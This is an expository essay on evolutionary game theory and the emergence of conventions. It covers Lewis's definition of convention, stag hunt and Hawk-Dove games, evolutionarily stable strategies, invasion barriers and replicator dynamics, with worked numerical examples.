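# How conventions emerge and hold in populations of interacting agents: evolutionary stability, replicator dynamics and hidden types

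## What a convention is, and how it is turned into a game

A convention is a way of acting that members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it. The usual example is driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left, as people do in Britain and Australia, would work about as well, but no driver gains by switching alone. Languages, money, dress codes and railway gauges are similar in some ways.

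Philosophers have mostly asked what a convention is, while economists have focused more on how a large population arrives at one when nobody is in charge. To study this, economists borrowed evolutionary game theory from biology. It studies many agents who interact repeatedly with changing partners and whose behaviour shifts towards whatever has worked well. The biologist John Maynard Smith founded the field in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle contests by display instead of fighting. Economists later found that much the same models describe people who learn and imitate, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007).

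### Lewis's definition

Other philosophical accounts still start from the one David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). The note *Convention for One* (2026), which argues that a single person can have conventions with her own future self, treats it as arguably the received view. Lewis was answering an objection about language from W. V. Quine and Morton White, who had argued that conventions are agreements and that people could not have agreed on the first language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement, only a recurring situation of a certain kind, which he called a coordination problem, and a shared history of solving it one way.

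Drivers on a two-lane road care little which side they drive on, as long as everyone drives on the same side, so each driver chooses by what they expect the others to do. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver could do better by switching sides alone. It is also what Lewis calls a coordination equilibrium, in which no one would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. A driver who keeps right wants the oncoming car to keep right too. A coordination problem is a situation in which people's interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria, each better for every person than anything they could get by departing from it alone.

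Precedent keeps the pattern going. A driver who has seen almost everyone keep right infers that an oncoming driver has seen the same and will also keep right. That gives him a reason to keep right, and when he does, he adds another case to the experience drivers share. He does not need to remember any particular case. In Lewis's view, the police do not make much difference either. A fine for driving on the left is a further reason to keep right, but if everyone else drove on the left, he would too, even with the threat of a fine.

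Lewis began with a rough definition and refined it in several steps. The version that most of the later discussion takes up, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurrent situation. R is a convention if and only if five things hold every time the situation arises among them, and it is common knowledge that they do:

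1. All of them follow R.
2. Each counts on the others to follow it.
3. They rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Given that all of them follow R, or all but one, each prefers that the last one follow it too.
5. There is a rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and each would have the same preference for general conformity to R′ if all but one followed that.

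Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause reflects the idea that conventions are arbitrary. Lewis eventually relaxed the first clause to allow occasional exceptions.

Philosophers have since attacked nearly every part of this. Margaret Gilbert pointed to conventions that hardly anyone observes any more, such as sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends on how likely a given solution was to emerge.

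An equilibrium explains why a pattern persists once everybody follows it. It leaves open how the pattern came about, as Pawlowitsch objects in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006), and this is the more serious gap for anyone who wants to know where conventions come from. Newton, in *Building Stable Conventions* (2018), is more generous and credits Lewis with the idea that conventions arise among people who follow simple adaptive rules. Lewis's book offers some support for that reading. It describes how residents of Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange cut off local calls after three minutes, came to take it for granted that the original caller would ring back. But Lewis has no theory of which regularity prevails, and his account of precedent applies only once the process is under way.

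### The economists' wider sense

Economists use the word more loosely. H. Peyton Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", or, formally, as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium. This definition keeps Lewis's conditions that people expect each other to conform and that there are alternatives, but drops common knowledge because it isn't needed. Young had already shown in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) that people can learn to coordinate without it, even if they are only slightly rational, know only part of what others did in the past and sometimes make mistakes.

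The payoffs alone cannot predict which side of the road drivers will settle on in equilibrium, because that depends on history. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (Uriarte and Sperlich, 2021) describes two ways this can happen. In the first, new pairs of oncoming drivers keep meeting, and some drivers remember how earlier meetings went. As cases accumulate, one side becomes more common until it replaces the other. In the second, districts with little traffic settle on different local customs, and the law later imposes one of them on the whole country.

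The wider sense also drops the requirement that people want others to conform. In Robert Sugden's example of property, whoever already holds a thing fights for it and anyone else gives way. This practice can be stable and widely expected, but a person who fights for what she holds does not want her rival to fight as well. The practice is therefore a convention by the economists' definition but not by Lewis's. Evolutionary models need the wider sense because the processes they describe respond to the payoff from an agent's own action, not to what she would like others to do. From here on, a convention is a stable pattern of behaviour in a recurring interaction that each agent follows because it expects the others to. It is still disputed whether a population that stays divided between two actions can have a convention.

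### A population that meets in pairs

In the basic model, pairs of agents are repeatedly drawn at random from a very large population. Each agent chooses action 1 or action 2 without knowing what its partner will choose. The game is symmetric, which means that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its partner's, whoever the two agents are. The population state is the share of agents who play each action. Since there are only two actions, the state can be described by $x$, the share who play action 1.

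A pure strategy plays one action for certain. A mixed strategy assigns each action a probability, such as playing action 1 two times in three. A strategy is a (symmetric) Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, meaning that an agent whose partner plays it can do no better than to play it too. The equilibrium is strict, or "proper" in Lewis's terminology, if every other reply does worse.

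Only two payoff differences matter for choosing between the actions. Let $g_1$ be the gain from playing 1 instead of 2 against a partner who plays 1, and $g_2$ the gain from playing 2 instead of 1 against a partner who plays 2. On the road, if matching gives a payoff of 1 and failing to match gives 0, both gains are 1.

An agent who meets a random member of the population faces action 1 with probability $x$ and action 2 with probability $1-x$. In the first case action 1 is better by $g_1$; in the second it is worse by $g_2$. On average, then, action 1 out-earns action 2 by

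$$x\,g_1 - (1-x)\,g_2 .$$

The two earn the same when this is zero, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{g_2}{g_1+g_2}.$$

If $x^*$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, it is the mixed equilibrium, in which both actions are used and earn the same. This equilibrium is not strict, because either action alone does as well against the mixture as the mixture itself does. Everyone playing action 1 is a strict equilibrium exactly when $g_1$ is positive, and everyone playing action 2 is one exactly when $g_2$ is positive. The signs of $g_1$ and $g_2$ therefore classify all such games in which neither gain is zero.

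| Signs | Kind of game | Symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1>0,\ g_2>0$ | Coordination | All play 1; all play 2; the mixture $x^*$ |
| $g_1<0,\ g_2<0$ | Anti-coordination | Only the mixture $x^*$ |
| $g_1>0,\ g_2<0$ | Dominance of action 1 | All play 1 |
| $g_1<0,\ g_2>0$ | Dominance of action 2 | All play 2 |

The road is a coordination game, with $x^* = 1/2$. The standard anti-coordination game is Hawk-Dove, in which two animals contest a resource and each either escalates or displays. Sandholm gives the resource a value $v$ and an injury a larger cost $c$. Two displayers split the resource, an escalator takes all of it from a displayer, and two escalators are each equally likely to win or be injured. With $v = 2$ and $c = 6$, an animal facing an escalator earns −2 by escalating and 0 by displaying, and an animal facing a displayer earns 2 by escalating and 1 by displaying. Taking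 escalation as action 1, $g_1 = -2$ and $g_2 = -1$, so one animal in three escalates at equilibrium, and in general the share is $v/c$.

When one action dominates, it is better whatever the partner does, so there is no population state where the two actions earn the same and the formula cannot give one. In Sandholm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 3 and 1. With cooperation as action 1, the gains are −1 and 1, which sum to zero, and defection earns exactly 1 more in every population state. Such a game cannot have a convention, because what an agent should do does not depend on what it expects others to do.

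Lewis thought the difference between doing the same thing and doing different things was "spurious", since it depends on how one describes the actions. In the telephone case, one person must ring and the other wait, but both can follow the single rule "ring back if and only if you made the call". The rule works because each person knows who made the call. Agents in the basic model have no such roles to go by, so the difference between coordination and anti-coordination is real there.

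### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller game alone. Lewis used the case too, and it makes a better test of theories about conventions than the road does, because its two equilibria are not equally good. Take these payoffs, which go to the agent choosing the row:

| | Partner hunts Stag | Partner hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
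| **Hare** | 3 | 2 |

With Stag as action 1, $g_1 = 4-3 = 1$ and $g_2 = 2-0 = 2$. Both are positive, so this is a coordination game in which all-Stag and all-Hare are strict equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is at $x^* = 2/(1+2) = 2/3$. At that state, a stag hunter earns $4 \times 2/3 = 8/3$ on average, and a hare hunter earns $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/3$, which is also $8/3$.

An agent should hunt stag only if she is more than two-thirds sure that her partner will too, even though everyone would earn 4 in an all-Stag population and only 2 in an all-Hare one. Lewis reasoned about expectations in the same way. In one of his examples, the first action earns 3 if the partner matches it and −26 if not, while the second earns 1 if matched and 0 otherwise. The gains from matching are 3 and 27, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.9, and Lewis likewise found that the first action is worth choosing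 only with more than 0.9 confidence. He used the confidence needed to measure how hard it is to coordinate on an equilibrium.

These payoffs also show how the two senses of "convention" differ. A hare hunter does better when her partner hunts stag (3) than when he also hunts hare (2), perhaps because there is less competition for the hares. So all-Hare is not a coordination equilibrium in Lewis's sense. All-Stag is the only one, and Lewis requires two for a coordination problem. In Rousseau's story as Lewis told it, a rabbit catcher eats equally badly whatever the others do, and on his first definition Lewis accepted general rabbit catching as a convention. But Seumas Miller pointed out that hare hunting fails the fourth clause of Lewis's final definition even in this story, because someone who is indifferent to what the others hunt does not prefer that they hunt hare. Stag hunting then lacks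 the alternative that the fifth clause requires. Miller concluded that a convention needs no conventional alternative. In the economists' sense, all-Stag and all-Hare can both be conventions, since both are equilibria that a population could come to expect.

Cooperation is easier when agents hunt in pairs than in Rousseau's stag hunt, where a single deserter from the group lets the stag escape. If nine in ten agents are willing to hunt stag, a random partner is willing 90% of the time. In a hunt that needs ten people, the other nine are all willing less than 40% of the time. Results about pairs therefore do not carry over to larger groups without further work.

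### Two readings of a mixed equilibrium

The number 2/3 can mean that each hunter randomises, going for stag two times in three, or that two thirds of the population always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare. John Nash suggested the second reading, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, in a passage of his 1950 dissertation that Bernergård and Wärneryd reprint in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011). He assumed that players are drawn at random from large populations and learn from experience how well each pure strategy does. They don't need to know the game fully or be capable of complex reasoning. He argued that if the frequencies of the strategies settle down, they form an equilibrium.

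In a very large population, both readings lead to the same calculation. An agent who meets a stranger from a population that is two-thirds stag hunters faces the same odds as one who meets a single partner who hunts stag with probability 2/3. This is why the Nash equilibria of the population game are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria of the two-player game, as Sandholm notes. To tell which reading is true, an observer would have to follow individuals and see whether the same person's choice varies, because the overall frequency of stag hunting is the same under both.

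In a finite population the readings differ, because no agent can meet herself. If twenty of thirty hunters hunt stag and ten hunt hare, each stag hunter has 19 stag hunters and 10 hare hunters as possible partners, so slightly less than two thirds of them hunt stag. She earns 76/29 on average and would earn 77/29 by switching to hare. A hare hunter has 20 stag hunters and 9 hare hunters as possible partners, so slightly more than two thirds of them hunt stag. He earns 78/29 and would earn 80/29 by switching to stag. Everyone therefore has a reason to change, and the divided state is not an equilibrium. Bernergård and Wärneryd prove that the same happens in a game like the road at every finite population size. The randomising reading avoids this problem, because an agent whose partners all randomise has exactly a 2/3 chance of meeting someone who hunts stag, whoever the partner is.

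Anti-coordination reverses the effect. In another of Bernergård and Wärneryd's examples, matching earns nothing, action 1 earns 2 against action 2, and action 2 earns 1 against action 1. The gains are −1 and −2, so $x^*$ is again 2/3. If thirty agents are divided twenty to ten as before, each earns 20/29 by staying put. Switching would earn an agent who plays action 1 only 19/29 and one who plays action 2 only 18/29. No agent therefore has a reason to switch, whereas every agent in the stag hunt did at the same division, and the difference is due entirely to the signs of $g_1$ and $g_2$.

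## When a strategy resists invasion: evolutionary stability

No single agent gains by leaving an equilibrium, but some leave anyway, by mistake, out of curiosity or because they have just arrived from a place with other habits. If these few earn more than everyone else, others will copy them and the equilibrium will break down. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, any rare alternative earns less and so does not spread.

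### The definition

The idea of evolutionary stability comes from a puzzle about why animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack an opponent who turns away. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce it and argued that restraint must also benefit the individual animal. They therefore looked for a strategy that no "mutant" strategy could beat in reproductive success once most of the population had adopted it.

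Write $u(p,q)$ for the average payoff of an agent who plays strategy $p$ against a partner who plays $q$, where either strategy may be pure or mixed. Then $p$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if two conditions hold for every other strategy $q$:

- Equilibrium: $u(p,p) \ge u(q,p)$.
- Tie-break: if $u(p,p) = u(q,p)$, then $u(p,q) > u(q,q)$.

The equilibrium condition makes $p$ a best reply to itself, so every ESS is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Price added the tie-break because of drift. If mutants do exactly as well as the incumbents against incumbents, selection does not hold them back, and they can by chance become common enough to meet each other often. Their payoffs in those meetings then affect whether they keep spreading.

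Another version of the definition, which Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, trace to Taylor and Jonker, puts the invaders into the population explicitly. Let a small share $\varepsilon$ play $q$ while everyone else plays $p$. The incumbents then out-earn the mutants by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,[u(p,p)-u(q,p)] + \varepsilon\,[u(p,q)-u(q,q)].$$

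The strategy $p$ is an ESS if, for every $q$, this expression is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The two versions agree because, when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero, in which case the second bracket does.

The *invasion barrier* against $q$ is the share of mutants below which the incumbents earn more. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of hare hunters enters an all-Stag population in the stag hunt of the last section. A stag hunter earns $4(1-\varepsilon)$ and a hare hunter earns $3(1-\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon$, so stag hunters do better as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. If stag hunters enter an all-Hare population instead, the incumbents do better until the newcomers reach 2/3. Each barrier is the distance from the all-Stag or all-Hare population to the mixed equilibrium at $x^*=2/3$. On the road, both barriers are 1/2.

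A mutant who hunts hare only some of the time moves the population less than one who always does, so the barrier against him is higher, and all-Stag resists any mutant whose share of the population is below 1/3. Biologists and economists call a threshold that holds for every mutant a uniform invasion barrier. Every ESS of a two-player game has one, as Blanc and Hansen note, but Igal Milchtaich found an ESS of a four-player game that does not. Without a uniform barrier, some mutants would face barriers below 1%, and a single one of them could invade a village of a hundred people.

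### Neutral stability, and why it is weaker than it looks

Neutral stability relaxes the tie-break from $>$ to $\ge$, so mutants may do as well as the incumbents but no better. Maynard Smith and Price overlooked this difference.

Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. An animal playing Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent attacks dangerously, and then hits back. Mouse also fights harmlessly but runs away from a dangerous attack. No strategy did better against Retaliator than Retaliator itself, and they called it an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), though they noted that Mouse did equally well. Neither Retaliator nor Mouse ever starts a dangerous fight, so they behave identically when they meet, and every pairing of the two earned 29.0. Retaliator therefore fails the tie-break and is only neutrally stable against Mouse.

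Mice gain no advantage themselves, but they can let a third strategy, Prober-Retaliator, invade a population of Retaliators. Prober-Retaliator occasionally tries a dangerous attack and presses on if the opponent does not hit back. It earns 26.9 against Retaliator, which is too little to invade, but 56.7 against Mouse. If a share $m$ of the population plays Mouse and nearly all the rest play Retaliator, probing does better when $26.9(1-m)+56.7m$ exceeds 29.0, which happens once $m$ passes about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price give the same figure as the point beyond which Prober-Retaliator takes over.

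*Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) treats this as a general weakness of neutral stability and separates the neutrally stable strategies open to such two-step invasions from those that are not. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, found that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an ESS and a great many are neutrally stable. But if the game is likely enough to continue, a stepping-stone path leads out of every equilibrium.

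### Both conventions of a coordination game are stable

A strict equilibrium is always an ESS. If $p$ is strict, then $u(p,p) > u(q,p)$ for every other $q$. The equilibrium condition therefore holds, and the tie-break condition never applies because no other strategy does as well against $p$ as $p$ itself.

Both conventions of a coordination game are strict equilibria, so both are evolutionarily stable. Driving on the left is as stable as driving on the right. All-Hare is an ESS, just as all-Stag is, although it gives everyone a lower payoff. A few people who start hunting stag among hare hunters usually catch nothing, even though everyone would gain if everyone switched.

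An equilibrium can still be open to invasion. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*, alter the stag hunt so that a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 4, the same as a stag hunter with that partner. Two hare hunters earn 3 each, and a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare still earns 0. All-Stag remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching. But a few hare hunters would spread, because they do as well as stag hunters when paired with a stag hunter and better when paired with a hare hunter. In the notation of the last section, $g_1$ has fallen to zero, so it no longer protects the convention.

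### The mixture fails in one game and succeeds in the other

Against the mixed equilibrium $x^*$, both actions earn the same, so every possible mutant ties with the incumbents and the tie-break decides everything. Take a mutant who plays action 1 with probability $y$. Against this mutant, action 1 out-earns action 2 by $y\,g_1-(1-y)\,g_2$, which equals $(g_1+g_2)(y-x^*)$. The incumbent plays action 1 more often than the mutant by $x^*-y$, so

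$$u(x^*,y)-u(y,y) = -(g_1+g_2)\,(y-x^*)^2 .$$

The square is positive for every mutant, which leaves the sign to $g_1+g_2$.

In a coordination game, both gains are positive and the mixture loses to every mutant. In the stag hunt, an agent who hunts stag two times in three earns $\tfrac23\times4+\tfrac13\times3 = 11/3$ against a pure Stag player, while Stag earns 4 against itself. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the population switches to pure Stag, the switchers earn $\varepsilon/3$ more than everyone else, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Pure Hare has a bigger advantage when it invades, because the mixture earns 2/3 against Hare while Hare earns 2 against itself. If either action becomes more common than it is in the mixture, it becomes the better choice.

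Hawk-Dove reverses this. The table shows the general payoffs beside those of the earlier example, where the resource is worth $v=2$ and an injury reduces the payoff by $c=6$.

| | Partner escalates (Hawk) | Partner displays (Dove) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | $(v-c)/2 = -2$ | $v = 2$ |
| **Dove** | $0$ | $v/2 = 1$ |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because each does worse against itself than the other does against it. The mixture that escalates one time in three resists both. It earns −2/3 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would earn −2, and 4/3 against a Dove, where another Dove would earn 1. Since $g_1+g_2=-c/2$, the mixture's advantage over a mutant that escalates with probability $y$ is $\tfrac{c}{2}(y-\tfrac vc)^2$, which is $3(y-\tfrac13)^2$ in this game. Blanc and Hansen work through the same game with an injury cost of 4 and get $2(y-\tfrac12)^2$, which matches the formula.

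The mixture is also the only ESS of an anti-coordination game, because it is the only symmetric equilibrium. Animals that play it earn 2/3 on average, less than the 1 they would earn if all of them displayed. The mixture is stable only when the agents cannot tell their positions apart. Reinhard Selten showed that when they can, for example as owner and intruder, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

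### A stable strategy and a stable population

If a population escalates one time in three, every animal may escalate at that rate, or the rate may describe only the population as a whole. The definition of an ESS assumes the first case: everyone plays the same strategy $p$ except the invaders, who play something else. A *stable population state* is a set of shares that the population returns to after a small disturbance, whichever individuals make them up. The literature uses "ESS" for both ideas. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the state. Here it always means the strategy.

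In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) allows a mixed ESS to take either form. With two actions, the arithmetic is the same for both. Suppose a third of the animals always escalate, and extra Hawks raise that share to 40%. Hawks now earn 0.4 on average and Doves 0.6, so the share of Hawks will fall if behaviour that earns more spreads. At 30%, Hawks earn 0.8 and Doves 0.7, so the share will rise. In the stag hunt, a similar disturbance grows. If 70% hunt stag instead of two thirds, Stag earns 2.8 and Hare 2.7, so still more people take up Stag.

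A coordinating population that happens to be divided at the mixed equilibrium will therefore not stay divided for long, whereas an anti-coordinating one without visible roles stays divided or keeps randomising. Whether this lasting division is a convention is less clear. The shares are stable and everyone may expect them. But unlike the driver, who would be hurt by switching, each agent does equally well with either action at exactly those shares, so its expectations give it no reason to choose one over the other.

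### What the concept leaves open

Driving on the left and driving on the right are both evolutionarily stable, so evolutionary stability alone cannot predict which one a country will adopt. Maynard Smith's answer was that a population's initial composition determines which ESS it reaches. The problem is specific to games like coordination games. An ESS that uses every available action is the only ESS in its game, because every other strategy $q$ ties with it and must lose the tie-break, so $q$ is not a best reply to itself. When a game has several ESSs, comparing their invasion barriers shows which is harder to dislodge. For example, all-Hare withstands an invasion twice as large as all-Stag does. Forecasting which one a population will reach also requires specifying how often people deviate and how fast the others respond.

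The definition also considers only one kind of mutant at a time. Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, give an example in which two players each get −1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. The only ESS plays each action half the time. If two mutants enter in equal numbers, one playing action 1 a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, the population as a whole still plays each action half the time. Everyone then earns −1/2, so the mutants are not driven out. Ghatak and colleagues prove that no mixed strategy can resist several mutants at once, because a mixture earns the average of what its component actions earn and so can't beat all of them when they enter together.

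This problem is less serious for conventions, because strict equilibria resist several small invasions at once, provided that the invaders are few in total. In the stag hunt, the Stag convention holds as long as less than a third of all play is Hare, however many groups the deviants come from. In the example of Ghatak and colleagues, the population state remains at one half even though the strategy is no longer the only one in use. But a large group that arrives together can exceed the barrier, and so can small groups that arrive in quick succession, before the earlier ones have changed their behaviour. The definition also assumes that mutants cannot recognise each other, which is not true of the "secret handshake" mutants discussed in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019).

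Some games have no ESS at all. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, John Haigh proved that every two-action game has one unless an agent's own choice makes no difference to its payoff, but that three actions are enough for the guarantee to fail. The familiar case is rock-paper-scissors, which *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) also uses to show that a game can have a Nash equilibrium without an ESS. The only candidate plays each action a third of the time. Against Rock it earns 0 on average, and Rock earns 0 against itself, so it fails the tie-break, though it is neutrally stable. Haigh's own example fails more badly:

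| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Action 2** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Action 2 is the best reply to action 1, action 3 to action 2, and action 1 to action 3, so no pure strategy can be stable. The only mixed equilibrium plays the actions with probabilities 11/37, 17/37 and 9/37. This mixture earns 82/37, or about 2.2, against action 3, while action 3 earns 3 against itself, so the mixture is not even neutrally stable. Maynard Smith reports that a simulated population playing a game of this kind cycled without settling, but he knew of no such game that modelled a real biological process.

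*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) proves that whole classes of games with two, three or four actions have no ESS that uses every action. Small changes to the payoffs do not take a game out of its class, so this result does not depend on exact payoffs. Such games can still have a pure ESS, and a coordination game with two strict equilibria has two. In games with many actions, it can be very hard to determine whether an ESS exists. Blanc and Hansen cite a proof by Vincent Conitzer that places this question in a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

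One remedy is to use a weaker condition, which requires a set of strategies to be stable as a whole even if no member of it is stable alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) describes a game with four actions in which the first two always earn the same as each other and more than the other two. Neither of the first two is an ESS, because the population can drift from one to the other. But however the population divides between them, anyone who tries the third or fourth action does worse, so the set of mixtures is stable. Many everyday practices may be like this, with small variations coming and going within a pattern that people keep to.

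The encyclopedia entry calls this approach static because the definition compares what incumbents and mutants earn without specifying how earnings change behaviour. Mutants who earn less will disappear only if strategies become rarer when they earn less. This happens under the replicator dynamics, where every ESS is a stable resting point. Chakraborty and colleagues have extended the idea to populations that never come to rest. They define an oscillatory counterpart of the evolutionarily stable state and prove that it is a stable limit cycle, a closed loop of population states that the population approaches whenever it starts nearby.

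## How copying success moves a population: replicator dynamics

In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed the replicator dynamics, which became the standard rule for how payoffs change behaviour. Under this rule, an action's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

### The equation

Taylor and Jonker had reproduction in mind. Suppose that $N_i$ agents play action $i$ and that each produces offspring, who play the same action, at the rate $b+u_i$. Here $b$ is a background birth rate and $u_i$ is what the action earns on average in the current population. The number of agents playing action $i$ then grows at the rate $b+u_i$, while the whole population grows at the average rate, $b+\bar u$. The share $x_i$ grows at the difference between the two, so $b$ drops out:

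$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(u_i-\bar u).$$

With two actions, the average payoff is $\bar u = x\,u_1+(1-x)\,u_2$, so $u_1-\bar u=(1-x)(u_1-u_2)$. Action 1 out-earns action 2 by $g_1x-g_2(1-x)$, as before, which gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[\,g_1x-g_2(1-x)\,].$$

The sign of the bracket determines the direction of change. The factor $x(1-x)$ affects only the speed, which is zero when everyone does the same thing.

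In the stag hunt, $g_1=1$ and $g_2=2$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3x-2).$$

Suppose 60% of the population hunt stag at the start. Stag earns 2.4 on average and Hare 2.6, so the share of stag hunters changes at the rate $0.6\times0.4\times(-0.2)=-0.048$, a fall of almost five percentage points per unit of time. (In one unit of time, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of the better action's users to the other's by about 2.7.) As stag hunters become rarer, each of them finds a willing partner less often, so the payoff gap widens. After about 4.6 units, fewer than 1% of the population still hunt stag.

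Now suppose that 70% hunt stag at the start. Stag then earns 0.1 more than Hare, so the share of stag hunters initially grows at a rate of $0.7\times0.3\times0.1=0.021$. It passes 99% after about 6.6 units of time.

### Basins of attraction

The possible states of this population form a line from 0, where everyone hunts hare, to 1, where everyone hunts stag. A population that starts below 2/3 moves left until everyone hunts hare, so the first two thirds of the line are the basin of attraction of all-Hare. A population that starts above 2/3 moves right until everyone hunts stag, so the last third is the basin of all-Stag. The mixed equilibrium at 2/3 belongs to neither basin. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) gives the same boundary for stag hunts in general, $g_2/(g_1+g_2)$ in the notation used here.

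Each basin is as wide as the invasion barrier of its convention. On the road, the two basins meet where half the population drives on each side. Hawk-Dove has only one basin. The equation becomes $x(1-x)(1-3x)$, so every population that contains both Hawks and Doves moves towards one third Hawks.

Copying successful agents can lower a population's average payoff. In the stag hunt that starts with 60% of agents hunting stag, the average payoff falls from 2.48 to 2. Each agent who switches to hare gains, but leaves the remaining stag hunters with fewer partners.

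With one population and two actions, the direction of change never reverses, so an observer who sees Stag spreading can predict the outcome. The direction can reverse when two groups with different preferences interact. In one of Helbing and Johansson's illustrations, one group prefers to be dressed at the beach and the other prefers to be naked, but everyone cares more about matching the people they meet. In simulations of games like this, a group's preferred behaviour can spread among its members at first and then collapse.

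### Resting points, equilibria and stability

A resting point is a state in which no share changes. It is *Lyapunov stable* if a population that starts near it stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the population also returns to it. The table shows how these properties relate to the equilibrium concepts from earlier sections.

| If a state is… | then it is also… | Does the reverse hold? |
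|---|---|---|
| a Nash equilibrium | a resting point | No |
| a Lyapunov stable resting point | a Nash equilibrium | No |
| an ESS | asymptotically stable | No |
| neutrally stable | Lyapunov stable | No |

A population can rest at a state that is not an equilibrium, because agents can only copy what someone is already doing. If everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no defector to copy, so everyone keeps cooperating. But this state is not stable, because a single defector would multiply. An equilibrium can also be unstable. In the stag hunt, the two-thirds mixture is an equilibrium, but the population moves away from it after any disturbance.

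A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows why the last two reverse implications fail. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, except that Rock earns 2 when it beats Scissors. At the mixed equilibrium, 4/12 of the population play Rock, 5/12 Paper and 3/12 Scissors. A population near these shares spirals back to them. But a mutant who plays Rock half the time and Scissors half the time does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. Against another such mutant, it earns 6/24, while the mixture earns 5/24 against that mutant. The mixture therefore fails the tie-break and is not even neutrally stable, although it is asymptotically stable. In Haigh's game from the last section, the population spirals outwards instead, passing ever closer to states in which nearly everyone plays action 1, then action 2, then action 3.

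With two actions and no zero gains, these complications disappear, and the asymptotically stable states are exactly the ESSs.

### Imitation in place of reproduction

Keeping right does not lead drivers to have more children, so the replicator equation needs a justification other than reproduction to describe conventions. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, found one by asking how a sensible person with little information would imitate others.

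In each round of Schlag's model, everyone chooses an action, receives a payoff that depends partly on luck, and then sees the action and payoff of one other person. They remember nothing from earlier rounds, and they know that payoffs lie between some minimum and maximum but not which action is better. Schlag looked for rules for choosing actions that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever payoffs the actions yield.

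The obvious rule of copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose a safe action always yields 2, while a risky one yields 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The risky action yields 4 on average, but when a safe player and a risky player compare results, the safe player has done better 60% of the time. Players therefore switch to the safe action more often than away from it, and in a large population it takes over.

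Schlag proved that a rule passes only if it meets two conditions. People must switch only to actions they have just observed, and when two people with different actions observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Of the rules that raise expected payoffs fastest, only one never copies a person who did worse. Under this rule, people copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the full range of possible payoffs. In the example, a risky player who meets a safe one switches with probability $0.6\times2/10=0.12$, and a safe player who meets a risky one switches with probability $0.4\times8/10=0.32$, so the better action now spreads.

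The replicator equation follows directly. Users of action 1 and action 2 observe each other at a rate proportional to $x(1-x)$, and the net flow per observation is proportional to the difference in the actions' average payoffs. Multiplying the two gives the two-action equation, up to a constant that sets the speed. In an earlier version of *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, agents meet at random to play a game, and the same rule is also the best there.

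The copying rule can also change which convention a population reaches. In the stag hunt, a stag hunter earns either 4, which is more than any hare hunter gets, or 0, which is less. Let $x$ be the share of stag hunters. If everyone copied whoever did better, a hare hunter who observes a stag hunter would switch with probability $x$, and a stag hunter who observes a hare hunter would switch with probability $1-x$. The tipping point would then be 1/2 instead of 2/3, so a population that starts with 60% stag hunters would end up all hunting stag, even though hare hunters earn more on average at the start.

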